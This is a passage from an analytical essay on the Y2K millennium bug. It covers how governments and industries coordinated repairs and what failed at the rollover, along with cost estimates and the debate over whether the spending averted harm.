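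The evidence that insurers pressed companies to do the work is weaker. GAO found eleven lawsuits over whether insurance covered Y2K problems, and companies such as Xerox and GTE wanted their insurers to pay for upgrades. The retailer Kmart's insurers argued that it had spent its money to comply with the 1998 disclosure Act, although that Act did not require any repairs. In these cases insurers were resisting paying for the work.

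### Persuasion in Britain

The British government relied more on persuasion. In September 1997 it set up Action 2000, a publicly funded private company, because it expected businesses to trust an adviser independent of both ministers and the computer industry. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) called this model crucial to the country's success. The government was assessing its own campaign, so the paper's descriptions of what Action 2000 did are more useful than its praise.

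Some government departments thought they could achieve little in the private sector without formal powers to demand information or action. Action 2000 brought essential service providers together in a forum, arranged independent assessments of each sector and published the results as colours. Blue meant that assessors had found no risk of material disruption. From April 1999 the results appeared in national newspaper advertisements. Action 2000 also made clear to members that it would publicly name organisations that fell behind.

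Persuasion therefore came with a threat, and regulators often helped. The water regulator, Ofwat, hired engineers who examined documents, questioned staff and watched tests. They rated the entire water industry amber in October 1998, and all of it had reached blue by June 1999. The Audit Commission put similar pressure on English councils. It assessed every council in early 1999 and ordered extra audits of 91 that seemed at risk or had not supplied enough information. In July only 6% of councils were blue, but by October all of them were. The improvement probably includes a lot of work that councils had already planned to finish that summer, so it was not all due to the auditors.

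### Who was missed

Bad publicity threatens a water company much more than a firm with twelve employees. Small firms often had no computer specialists, and no regulator was checking their progress. Action 2000 thought the main risk to the British economy came from the 250,000 companies with 10 to 249 employees, which produced about 30% of national output. In March 1998, more than a quarter of British businesses had not started work on Y2K.

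Action 2000 reached small firms through advertisements, a telephone helpline and inserts in bank statements. British lawyers had advised companies to keep quiet, so in July 1998, three months before the American disclosure Act, Action 2000 launched Pledge 2000, a promise to cooperate rather than sue. More than 6,500 organisations signed. The government spent £26 million on a training programme called Bug Busters. Few firms enrolled while the courses carried a small charge, so the government made them free and eventually trained over 44,000 people. When hotels and caterers in Devon and Cornwall fell behind, Action 2000 appointed a regional manager to work with local business groups, because it had found that national trade associations took too long to bring in.

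By October 1999, its survey rated 99% of the largest listed companies, 93% of businesses with more than 250 employees and 86% of small and medium-sized firms as "on course/complete". The government's review elsewhere says that 86% of the smaller firms "achieved Year 2000 readiness", which is a stronger claim because firms that were on course had not necessarily finished. If the other 14% were behind schedule, and the same share applied to the 250,000 companies that Action 2000 worried about most, about 35,000 of those companies were behind with three months to go.

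American officials had similar trouble reaching everyone. Medicare's administrators contacted about 1.2 million doctors, hospitals and other providers directly, but by mid-February 2000 they had received over 50,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099 from 872 senders. They traced most of these claims to providers that had not upgraded their systems. The number of senders is small, but it excludes any provider whose faults did not put a wrong date on a claim.

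## How did sectors and countries coordinate?

The Social Security Administration could repair its own software, but it could not pay anyone until state offices and banks were ready too. Other organisations also depended on systems they did not own. From February 1998, the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion tried to address these dependencies one industry at a time. Its chairman, John Koskinen, had been a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget, where he coordinated agencies during the government shutdowns of 1995.

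### The President's Council

In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, Koskinen recalls asking each agency head for a representative who knew the whole agency and could make decisions on the spot. Independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve usually resist White House initiatives, but all agreed to join.

At an early meeting, Council members spent an afternoon listing the areas outside the federal government where computer failures would cause serious trouble for the country. The list grew from obvious ones such as electricity and finance to 25, including drug companies and water treatment. The Council set up a working group for each area under a federal agency that dealt with the industry, and asked national trade associations to share the work. Many associations objected that they lobbied and wrote policy papers but never organised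 operations. Koskinen also had to convince them that the government wanted to help rather than give orders. According to GAO, which had recommended organising by sector, the Council eventually had more than 25 groups working with over 250 organisations.

Koskinen used the prospect of embarrassment to get every state to appoint a Y2K coordinator. He arranged a meeting with the National Governors' Association and invited each state to send its coordinator, expecting that governors without one would quickly find one. Federal and state officials had already agreed, at a meeting in Pennsylvania in October 1997, to use four-digit years when they exchanged data, which prevents the faults that mismatched pivot years can cause. States also ran ten of the 43 federal programmes that OMB classed as "high impact", such as food stamps. OMB made one agency responsible for each programme and told it to bring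 its partners together.

Koskinen persuaded the working groups to publish progress reports every quarter from January 1999. The oil and gas industry feared that people would panic if it admitted to being only 40% finished. He answered that people would trust a low figure, since an industry that wanted to lie would say it was done, and that they would then believe the industry when it later announced it had finished. The first summary was a poor test of this idea because it contained few figures on readiness and described almost nothing but the coordination process, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

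### Electric power

The electricity industry soon published more figures than that. It also had a hard job. GAO reported that almost all the systems utilities used to monitor and control equipment remotely contained embedded processors that might have date faults. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion opened a national campaign with electric power in July 1998. The Department of Energy, which led the sector's working group, asked the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, to assess the power companies.

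NERC collected the information on standard forms. On one form for NERC (1999), a utility reported whether each critical system at its non-nuclear power stations was ready, including fuel supply, boiler controls, turbines, water treatment and communications. NERC combined the answers and reported to the department every quarter. It published its first comprehensive report on 17 September 1998, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Analysis* (1998).

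In November 1998, utilities had completed an average of 44% of their repairs and testing. By the end of December, the average was above 50%, and 98% of electric systems in the United States and Canada were taking part. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Digest* reported that NERC would "chase after" the other 2%. IndustryWeek's *Electric Utility Industry Ready For 2000, Says Y2K Report* cited a later report that the work was more than 75% complete. In August 1999, NERC's *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* announced that more than 99% of critical elements were ready.

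These percentages are easy to misread, because a utility that has finished half of its testing may have very few faulty systems if much of its equipment never had a serious fault. Enterprise Systems Journal's *NERC Report Says Power Grid Safe from Y2K* (1999) took the December figure to mean that only about half of the critical systems were free of possible Y2K problems, but it also reported that tests so far had pointed to wrong dates in logs and on screens rather than blackouts.

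The figures also came from the companies themselves, which had an obvious reason to look good. However, GAO reported in April 1999 that nearly half of the utilities that responded did not expect to meet the industry's own June 1999 target, which they were unlikely to have admitted if they only wanted to reassure people. The Department of Energy told GAO that the arrangement let it monitor progress, see where the industry needed its help, and deal with companies' worries about privacy and competition.

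### Wall Street's joint tests

Forms can show whether each company thinks it is ready, but not whether the companies' systems work together. A share trade passes from a broker to an exchange and then to the organisations that settle it, so a date error at any of them can spoil it. The Securities Industry Association, a trade body, tested these links in a trial run in July 1998. CBS News reported that computers failed to recognise valid test symbols and that some trades went to the wrong exchange. The trial also left out foreign firms and markets. The association's project manager told LLRX that one could not say everything had gone well without qualification.

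The main test took place on weekends in March and April 1999. According to Newswise, firms set their clocks to 29 December 1999 on the first weekend, to 30 and 31 December on the next two, and to 3 January 2000 on the fourth. At the time, trades took three business days to settle, so firms could follow a trade made on the simulated 29 December until it settled on the simulated 3 January.

Almost 400 firms took part in the test, along with the exchanges and clearing agencies, and the SEC put the cost at more than $100 million. The firms achieved more than 97% of the almost 260,000 expected results. That leaves up to 7,800 failures, but the SEC counted only four Y2K errors, all of which the firms quickly repaired.

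The test was a very expensive way to find faults, at more than $25 million per date error, but the firms had already repaired their own systems and none of them could check the whole chain alone. It cost about 2% of the SEC's $5 billion figure for the industry's preparations, which seems a reasonable price for evidence that the other repairs worked together.

### Shared risks and shared answers

Industries depended on each other, so they had reason to check each other's readiness even when nobody organised it. Banks could not move money without communications, and telephone equipment needed electricity. In early 1998, airlines, airports and aircraft manufacturers told the Federal Aviation Administration that their own repairs would be irrelevant if the agency's systems were not ready, as GAO told Congress that March. A bank's assessment of a telephone company deserves more trust than the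 company's own because the bank will suffer if it judges too generously, although the bank probably knows less about telephone switches.

Organisations that used the same equipment could share test results. The Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs set up a website, the Federal Y2K Biomedical Equipment Clearinghouse, where a hospital could look up a device and follow a link to the manufacturer's information. The site received about 317,000 enquiries between April 1998 and September 1999, or roughly 17,600 a month. This shows strong demand, but not how many hospitals used the site or what they did with the answers.

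Some organisations built similar databases but kept the details private for liability or security reasons. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) concluded that this secrecy had gained them little. Details about individual medical devices helped people decide what to repair, but private information about whole organisations, such as airports, was usually no more accurate than public information.

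### The United Nations and the Cooperation Center

Koskinen visited the United Nations in spring 1998, but by summer he saw that the organisation would not take on Y2K by itself. With the help of Pakistan's ambassador, Ahmad Kamal, he arranged for member countries to be invited to a meeting that December. He hoped for about 30 countries, and around 120 sent delegates, although he later told Congress that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". More than 170 countries attended a second meeting in June 1999, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reports that nearly all of them had begun a serious national effort by then.

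The delegates in December saw a need for an international body to coordinate the work, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center was set up in February 1999 under UN auspices with money from the World Bank. It was never officially part of either institution, so its director, Bruce McConnell, and his staff could deal with governments in the name of both while avoiding much of the usual delay. They sent bulletins to more than 400 people in over 170 countries about every ten days and helped organise 45 regional conferences. Countries that started late could use the results of those that had already tested the same kinds of equipment. The Senate committee thought this had probably helped them catch up, and it was one of several reasons suggested for why there were surprisingly few problems abroad.

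The Center's final report says that national coordinators' forecasts were almost always more accurate than those of outsiders. For example, some outsiders worried about Russian natural gas supplies, but a Finnish gas company that depended on them entirely correctly said they were safe. The report's assessment was not independent, because the Center had worked closely with the coordinators and gave them a draft to review.

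The coordinators' reports were less reliable after the rollover. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents on the Center's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. This may be because coordinators could be blamed for overly optimistic predictions but had little to gain from announcing a small fault that was already fixed.

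### The command centre

The President's Council set up an Information Coordination Center in Washington for the rollover. Koskinen explained in *The Interview* that existing emergency centres were built for disasters in one area, such as a hurricane that hits five states. On 1 January he would need information from 180 countries, all 50 states and every critical industry at once. Taking over an existing centre would also have left it unable to handle any other emergency that night.

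Senator Robert Bennett questioned whether it was wise to spend $40–50 million on such a short-lived centre. Officials defended the cost as an investment in monitoring future cyberattacks, according to Government Executive's *Feds draw lessons for computer security from Y2K* (1999). The centre would collect reports and help people find experts, but Koskinen stressed that it would not make decisions or repair crashed computers. The agencies and industry associations responsible for each sector would do the practical work.

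The centre assumed every sector was "green", or working normally, unless someone reported a problem. A significant incident would change the sector's rating to yellow, for caution, or red, for significant disruption. Eleven private organisations collected information from industries such as electric power and telecommunications and passed it on. The centre had about 175 to 200 staff, and Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reports that they worked around the clock from 30 December to 3 January.

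Reporting only exceptions saves a lot of work, but it makes a sector that has lost contact look the same as one that is fine. This was a real risk because many of the organisations were not used to reporting incidents as they happened. The centre had also started late, and its reporting system had problems in a December exercise. The Senate committee still judged that the centre had done its job. Since no major crisis occurred, nobody found out whether it could have coped with several red sectors at once.

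### Attempts to reuse the machinery

Officials were thinking about cyberattacks well before the rollover. In May 1998, Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, which set a goal that the country be able to protect its critical infrastructure, such as power and banking, within five years. In October 1999, the command centre sponsored a workshop near London, where analysts expected malicious activity to increase around the new year, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cyber Infrastructure and Malicious Expectations during the Y2K Transition Period* (1999).

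GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1999) proposed protecting critical infrastructure with methods used for Y2K, including leadership from the top, standard guidance, sector partnerships and regular monitoring. Work on the directive lagged behind the Y2K effort in several of these areas. Its coordinating group was less visible than Koskinen's Council and involved fewer agencies, and no routine reports tracked agencies' security the way OMB's quarterly reports tracked their Y2K repairs. Auditors had found significant security weaknesses at 22 of the largest federal agencies. GAO also noted that agencies could list and rank their systems once for Y2K, but would have to keep doing so for security because the risks change.

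Officials disagreed about how to pay for this. Koskinen thought that agencies could put security in their normal budgets, since the work had no end date and they could plan for it. The chair of a federal committee on protecting infrastructure replied that agencies' technology chiefs would have serious problems without extra money like the Y2K emergency fund. Koskinen was right that ongoing work needs a permanent budget, but an agency with years of neglected repairs may also need emergency money.

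The government and its partners quickly dismantled the Y2K organisation. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the Cooperation Center was due to follow on 1 March. The President's Council ended on 31 March, according to The IT Law Wiki, and the command centre also closed that year. Harris Miller, head of the Information Technology Association of America, told IT World Canada that the administration had shut the network down over his industry's strong objections. In September 2000, more than five months after the Council ended, GAO warned against losing the momentum of the Y2K work.

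Organising by sector continued after Y2K in the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where companies in one industry exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Finance and telecommunications had such centres by mid-June 2000, and officials expected several more that year. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the centres came from the 1998 directive, which had originally called for a single centre. But the official in charge of the directive's work told GAO that he was using the same kind of partnership as the Y2K effort.

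After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several people wanted to revive the Y2K network. Koskinen argued that a network across the economy was even more necessary because the new threat had no clear form or date. NERC's president asked other utility chiefs what they thought of the idea. Government Executive's *Microsoft security expert advocates rebirth of Y2K center* (2001) reports that Howard Schmidt, Microsoft's security chief, wanted to revive the command centre to give early warnings, especially to small and medium-sized companies.

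Schmidt's other remarks weaken his case a little. He said that when the Nimda virus spread in September 2001, officials and software companies were on the phone together within hours, and he doubted they could have managed this two years earlier. The Y2K network was almost at its peak then. Preparing for a known fault on a known date apparently had not made its members ready to respond together to an attack.

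McConnell gave a more favourable account in Nextgov's *Y2K lessons learned* (2002). After 200,000 telephone lines failed in New York on 11 September, the city and the telephone company Verizon restored service with procedures they had developed for Y2K. The New York Stock Exchange used its Y2K test methods to check its backup trading system. McConnell had led the international Y2K effort and now ran a consulting firm, so he had reasons to praise the old methods, but he cited specific cases of their reuse. Those cases all involved restoring services after physical destruction. He was much less positive about computer security. Few organisations were checking their trading partners' defences, and he thought only the financial sector was sharing enough information.

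In *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a study for the research institute RAND, David Mussington (2002) examined what Y2K meant for research on protecting infrastructure. He reviewed the literature, interviewed computer experts and held a workshop with people who had worked on Y2K repairs. He concluded that complex systems were producing new vulnerabilities much faster than people were learning to understand them, and that criminals, terrorists or foreign states might exploit these without limit. He therefore wanted the government to give high priority to research that would provide real data and models of such systems.

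According to the National Academies, Mussington also emphasised decentralised information sharing across organisations and countries. This is a better argument for keeping the sector networks than for rebuilding a command centre. But the networks worked in the 1990s partly because everyone knew what fault to look for, while Mussington's research programme was meant for systems whose weaknesses nobody yet understood.

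## What failed at the rollover, and what did the effort cost?

By the end of February 2000, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem had heard of hundreds of computer problems. It judged that organisations had corrected most of them quickly and that none had caused serious disruption. The failure with the worst documented effects on patients was already under way in an English hospital, but nobody traced it until May.

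### The screening error in Sheffield

A laboratory at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield used a program, written there twelve years earlier, to estimate a pregnant woman's chance of having a child with Down's syndrome. The estimate depends partly on her age, which the program calculated wrongly from 1 January 2000. By 23 May, the laboratory had reported 158 high-risk pregnancies as low-risk. *An Investigation into Error Detection and Recovery in UK National Health Service* (Chozos, 2009) reconstructs the failure from the official inquiry's report.

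Doctors normally offered high-risk women a much more definitive test, of the fluid around the fetus, but these women were not offered it at the usual time. According to Chozos, two of them had children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, which also drew on the inquiry, reports four births and two abortions. Both counts are small relative to the 158 women because most women in the high-risk group have an unaffected child.

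The laboratory had several warnings. In mid-January a nurse at another hospital rang to say that too few pregnancies were being classed as high-risk. She rang again about an older woman with a low-risk result, although the laboratory was supposed to class all women over 35 as high-risk. A laboratory scientist asked the colleague who had run the program's Y2K tests, which had missed the fault. Told that everything was fine, the scientist did not log the complaint. A midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern in the spring. In May the scientist corrected two women's dates of birth and noticed that the calculated risk stayed the same. Once the program's maintainer looked at it, he found and fixed the fault in 37 minutes.

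### Failures in the United States

At midnight Greenwich time on 31 December, a fault in a ground station left the US Defense Department unable to process data from one of its intelligence satellite systems. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000), spokesman Kenneth Bacon said the Y2K repair itself had caused the failure. Technicians had tested each section of the repair separately, but not together, because that would have required shutting the system down. Two sections turned out to be incompatible. When a reporter asked whether it would have been better to plan an outage for the test while other systems could cover the gap, Bacon said he could not answer that.

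Staff discovered the failure at about 7 p.m. in Washington. CBS News reported that, shortly before midnight, a backup was handling more than half of the incoming data. Staff raised this to about 90% over the next two days, and the normal system was fully restored by 3 January. Some data was permanently lost. Bacon called the effect insignificant because other systems overlapped with this one. His claim is plausible for warnings of an attack, but the department could not examine the lost data to see what else it had missed.

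Also at midnight Greenwich time, wind shear detectors failed at eight sites, including Atlanta, Denver and New York's LaGuardia. Wind shear is a sudden change of wind that can endanger aircraft near the ground. Staff restarted the detectors, which took five minutes at one site and 2 hours 12 minutes at the slowest. The airports were partly lucky, because the aviation agency had no backup and GAO noted that severe weather could have made the failure matter.

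GAO also recorded failures that held up money or public services:

| What failed | Effect | Duration | What contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's link for Medicare payments | At least $50 million paid late | Payments one day late; link repaired on 6 January | Contractors sent the data on diskettes by overnight mail |
| Medicare providers' own software | At least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, from 872 senders | Count runs to mid-February | Medicare returned the claims |
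| Card software at over 7,000 small merchants | Over 470,000 duplicate charges | Most corrected by 26 January | Card companies refused to settle payments until merchants upgraded |
| A link between the Chicago Federal Reserve and the Treasury | Nearly $700,000 in tax payments from 68 banks held up | One day | Staff repaired it overnight and backdated the payments |
| Telephone claims for unemployment benefit | About 100 people affected in Florida and fewer than 50 in Kentucky | Until 4 January in Florida and 7 January in Kentucky | Claimants posted paper forms |
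| Navajo Nation police dispatch | Seven of eight servers failed | Until 19 January | Staff dispatched officers manually |

The merchants had not installed an upgrade, although the card software's maker said it had told them in February 1999 that they would need one. Most of the Medicare providers had not installed an upgrade either. One Medicare contractor corrected about 11,000 misdated claims itself, until the agency told it to stop changing claims without the providers' agreement.

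Many other failures were trivial, such as the 800 slot machines in Delaware that shut down because they read the date as 1 January 1900. As with the satellite system, some failures were caused by the repairs themselves. In Milwaukee, the telephone company Ameritech had to reprint part of its directory because its Y2K update had filled the government listings with errors. In Manatee County, Florida, faulty Y2K changes delayed correct utility bills for 20,000 customers by a month.

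### Other countries and other dates

The Senate committee compiled its list of foreign failures from news services and other sources, and could not verify each one or confirm that Y2K was the cause. The list includes a fault that cut a Ukrainian nuclear power station's output by 45%, a failed boiler pump that left 8,900 people in Russia's far east without heat, and dialysis machine failures in Egypt.

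Some governments reported specific failures. Kazakhstan said that staff at a power station had been running one process by hand since 1 January because it lacked the money to replace faulty systems. Each power unit had 250 devices to control. In Sudan, a software fault delayed communications between two banks by two days. A Sri Lankan hospital could not use a heart monitor. GAO told Congress on 27 January 2000 that no medical device fault abroad had reportedly affected patient safety, although Sheffield's program had by then been giving wrong results for almost four weeks.

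Some failures came before the new year. In Britain, about 5% of the card terminals that banks supplied to shops had trouble in late December because they checked dates four days ahead. The banks and retailers had largely fixed the problem by the morning of 30 December. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency telephone system broke down on 29 December during Y2K testing.

The next risky date was 29 February. Years ending in 00 are usually not leap years, but 2000 was, and some programmers had overlooked this. *Y2K*, from the US military news service DVIDS, reports that 18 months of Defense Department tests had found almost as many leap-year faults as new-year ones. On 29 February, Louisiana's system for checking who was eligible for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, rejected the date. It was out of service for about ten hours, but staff had other ways to check eligibility.

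### Why the record is incomplete

The Senate committee doubted that anyone would ever know the full extent of the problems, because companies, like national coordinators, had little to gain from announcing a fault they could quietly fix. According to Deseret News, Senator Bennett said that people later denied some of the foreign problems his committee knew about, simply out of embarrassment. Britain, Canada and Norway were among the 32 countries that officially reported no incidents. Yet the committee's list includes failed prison doors in British Columbia and malfunctioning X-ray machines in Norway, and the committee also cites surveys in which about 5% of private firms in Britain had computer failures.

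The official reporting system was also designed to collect only failures that disrupted a service. Organisations could mention smaller faults in a remarks section, but many did not. The government could not make private companies report, and Koskinen said on 3 January that some were probably having glitches and keeping quiet about them. Abroad, American embassies mostly reported what any customer would notice, such as whether the power and telephones worked.

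Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said the Pentagon had never before publicly acknowledged a breakdown in its spy satellite system, and did so this time because the government had promised to report Y2K failures. At 9:30 that evening, the admiral in charge of the department's Y2K monitoring had assured reporters that there were no glitches, but nobody had told him about the one discovered at 7 p.m.

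Some sources overreported Y2K failures. The Food and Drug Administration investigated a website's claim that a hospital dispensing system had failed and found it false. The Senate committee's list also includes a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada, without giving a cause. But false reports were easier to correct than missing ones, so the record probably omits far more failures than it wrongly includes.

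### What the work cost

In February 1997, the 24 largest federal agencies expected to spend $2.3 billion on Y2K. Their estimate reached $5 billion by May 1998 and $8.7 billion by May 1999, according to GAO. The Defense, Treasury and health departments accounted for more than four-fifths of the increase. The health department's estimate rose from $91 million to $1.1 billion. Many agencies said they needed emergency money for work they had not planned for, such as independent checks, help for outside partners and new personal computers.

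The figure usually given for federal spending is $8.5 billion, the Senate committee's headline number. The committee also quoted an OMB estimate of $8.34 billion. OMB's own last report before the rollover gives $8.38 billion, up from about $8 billion in May 1999. GAO's figure of $8.7 billion is higher because GAO added up everything the agencies submitted, while OMB left out some items, including $311 million that Medicare would need only if its systems failed.

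The best-documented national estimate comes from the Commerce Department. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999) combined several cautious estimates to put the cost to American government and business at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. This figure covers 1995 to 2001, so part of it was a forecast, and it allows for breakdowns after the date change (Government Executive, *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion*, 1999). The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* gives $114 billion for the same years, so "about $100 billion" may be heavily rounded.

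*World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (Nextgov, 1999) reports that Koskinen, at a news conference on 1 January, put worldwide spending at $200 billion, half of it American. His American figure may not be independent of the Commerce study, because his Council had requested that study. The Senate committee also quoted figures from the research firms Gartner and International Data Corporation and from a *Newsweek* journalist, but did not explain how those figures were reached.

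| Source of estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Campbell | about $100 billion | – |
| Koskinen, in Nextgov | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | – |
| *Newsweek* journalist | – | $500 billion |

Earlier forecasts were higher still. *Y2K cost savings will prove expensive* (1999) put the worldwide cost at between $600 billion and $1.6 trillion.

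### Why the totals are soft

Organisations had no common way of estimating their costs. Many counted their lines of code and allowed about a dollar per line for assessment, repair and testing. At that rate, the Social Security Administration's 35 million lines would have cost about $35 million. This method is quick, but it assigns the same cost to a line in a well-documented program as to one in a program that nobody understands, and it leaves out embedded chips. Organisations could have corrected such estimates later from spending records, but several large federal agencies did not track what they spent.

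The totals also include equipment that organisations would have bought anyway. About two-fifths of the emergency money released to civilian agencies by May 1999 was for a category made up mainly of new personal computers and network equipment. Some agencies said their old machines could not be repaired, while others thought repairing obsolete ones would be a waste of money. If an agency replaced a computer in 1999 instead of 2001, it lost two years of use from the old machine, so only part of the new machine's price was a Y2K cost. Brown and Campbell accepted that some Y2K spending only brought forward purchases, but did not estimate how much.

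The spending totals understate the cost of the effort because they leave out any benefits the public had to wait for when other projects were postponed. Medicare's administrators delayed all or part of seven changes that a 1997 budget law required. Congress put off 13 tax provisions because the IRS feared they would interfere with its repairs, and the housing department suspended work on connecting three critical systems. GAO did not know how much work agencies had postponed across the government.

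### Benefits besides avoided failures

The Senate committee credited Y2K with modernising many organisations' technology. The Postal Service, for example, completely renovated its computer infrastructure. Agencies used their new inventories to retire systems of little value, and some adopted stricter rules for testing and changing software. The transportation secretary said that before Y2K he had not fully recognised how much his sector relied on technology. Many communities and states updated their disaster plans, and for the first time emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty and in direct contact with the federal emergency agency at the same time.

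These benefits are real, but neither GAO nor the Senate committee put a dollar value on them. New equipment is also easy to count twice. Lamonts, an American clothing chain, spent $10 million on new tills and other hardware as part of its Y2K work. An accountant could subtract the tills' ordinary value from the cost of Y2K or list it as a benefit, but not both. Lamonts filed for bankruptcy protection soon afterwards and blamed slow sales and unexpected Y2K costs.

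The Y2K effort had mixed side effects for computer security. The Senate committee thought that Y2K had made executives take security more seriously. But security was one of the needs that had grown while agencies concentrated on date repairs, and organisations had opened their systems to large numbers of outside programmers. GAO criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for giving foreign nationals access to highly sensitive systems, and in February 2000 the committee still did not know whether this had compromised the systems.

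## Did the spending avert harm?

American governments and businesses spent about $100 billion on Y2K, and very little went wrong. The repairs may have prevented serious failures, or there may have been few to prevent. Nobody could observe what would have happened without the preparation. The closest evidence is the faults that people found in tests and the experience of countries and firms that prepared less.

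Tests found faults in weapons, ships and factories, so some of the repairs were worth making. The case for repairing nearly everything is much weaker. Supporters and critics of the spending disagree less than their language suggests. Even John Quiggin, an Australian economist who thinks most of the money was wasted, would have accepted a vigorous repair effort for the most critical systems.

### The case for fixing on failure

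Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that organisations should have let most systems fail and then fixed them, except the few that had to work continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation computer. Organisations already treated most software errors this way, and their staff were used to working around a broken computer. Where designers could not accept a failure, they added an independent backup or made the equipment stop safely, as with level crossing barriers that drop when they lose power.

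Quiggin was especially doubtful about the risk from embedded systems. He argued that a brief loss of power, such as during a battery change, can reset a device's clock, so a device that needed the right date to work would have failed long before 2000. He also argued that programs must have miscalculated dates in every leap year since the 1960s, yet nobody had thought the resulting problems worth publicising.

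Quiggin's main evidence came from countries that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. According to Quiggin, Eastern European countries ignored the problem almost entirely. In November 1999 a British body called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The United States and Australia planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some countries, and partly did so. These precautions proved unnecessary. In the blog post *Mini Y2K on the way*, Quiggin (2005) called the lack of trouble in such countries "clear evidence that the risks were overstated".

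Quiggin made a similar argument about small American firms. The President's Council had worried about the country's 23 million small businesses, but heard of few failures among them. In its final report, which Quiggin quotes, the Council explained that firms tend not to report problems they can fix quickly. It added that over 70% of companies in surveys had already had Y2K glitches before the rollover, and that the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin took this to mean that most small firms had successfully fixed their systems when they failed, and that large organisations could have done the same with most of theirs. He wrote that unprepared schools also had few problems, but gave no figures.

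The Council's explanation supports Quiggin's argument more than the Council's own. If firms could repair faults before anyone noticed, they had less reason to pay to find every fault in advance.

Quiggin also explained why so many organisations might have overspent. Managers who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money but a lot of blame if a system failed. Recommending that everything be repaired carried almost no risk, because they could credit the repairs if nothing happened. The risk of lawsuits strengthened this incentive, especially in the United States. These incentives could plausibly lead an organisation to overspend on a small threat, but managers would have had the same incentives if the threat had been large, so they are not evidence of its size.

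### The Cambridge survey

Ross Anderson, a sceptic, taught computer security at the University of Cambridge and sat on its Y2K committee. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), published on 11 December 1999, three weeks before the rollover, reported what the university had found in its own systems. Anderson thought the university resembled a broad sample of small and medium-sized businesses, because its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges treated patients, housed and fed students, ran particle accelerators and flew aircraft for aerial photography.

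Each university department listed its systems, identified the critical ones, and either tested them or asked the supplier about them. Most systems were fine, and most of the others only needed their date reset after the new year. Some had faults that did not matter to their users. For example, a heart recorder would put the wrong date on its tape, but staff read the tapes immediately and filed only the report. The university had to replace a few systems, including instruments for measuring radioactivity, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms. Even these would not have caused a catastrophe. Someone could fit an ordinary metal lock to a door in half an hour, for example. Anderson concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing, and that a small-business owner who did nothing was probably acting rationally.

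Anderson made this forecast before the outcome was known, and it held up well. But it depended on manufacturers having already supplied patches for all the major equipment with date faults, such as magnetic resonance scanners. He set those machines aside before concluding that none of the rest could have caused a catastrophe. He thought the manufacturers would have faced lawsuits if they had not supplied the patches. His survey is therefore good evidence that customers could safely do little once the patches existed, but not that manufacturers could have done little too.

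A university can also recover from a computer failure fairly easily. Anderson pointed out that Cambridge could send its students home and teach the missing term in the summer, as it had during epidemics of plague. The screening laboratory in Sheffield could not make up for a failure in this way, and its staff took almost five months to find a fault that took 37 minutes to correct. Fixing on failure works only if people notice the failure and can repair it before it does much harm.

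### Faults caught in testing

The most detailed reply to the sceptics comes from Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer. He led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K services for several years and later audited the programme of Britain's air traffic control service, so he knew the work at first hand but had also sold it. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, listed faults that people had found in time:

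- The British defence ministry discovered that a fault in the equipment that activates its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have made them inoperable.
- A Swedish utility set a nuclear reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down.
- The carmaker Chrysler put the clocks of an assembly plant forward in 1997, and the security system would not let anyone in or out.
- The US Coast Guard found errors that would have cost ships their steering control and disabled their fire detection.
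- Thomas's own consultants found an error on BP's oil platforms, and BP told them that this one discovery justified its whole Y2K programme.

Another of his examples shows how rare such faults were. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% of them used dates, and 4% of those had date faults, or about three controllers. Kraft still considered every controller critical, because it would have to stop a production line if it could not be sure that the food was properly cooked. So a company could have good reasons to inspect hundreds of devices even if it found almost no faults.

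Some of these stories have weak sources. Thomas took the Swedish and Coast Guard cases from a single website. In a passage he quoted from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, the same aluminium plant is first in Western Australia and then in New Zealand. Finding a fault in a test also doesn't show that fixing it averted a disaster. The Swedish reactor shut itself down, as Quiggin would expect of well-designed equipment, and the result would have been lost electricity rather than a nuclear accident. The missiles and the ships' steering are more worrying, but Quiggin could classify them as critical systems that deserved repair anyway.

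The aluminium plant is still a useful case if the story is true, because it involved a real failure. On 31 December 1996, its control software could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. The plant shut down and the failure damaged its equipment. That damage contradicts Quiggin's suggestion that earlier leap-year faults must have been trivial because nobody publicised them. Operators of a sister plant in Tasmania, which used the same software, had not prepared for the fault, but they avoided the damage because they heard about the shutdown in time to override their system by hand.

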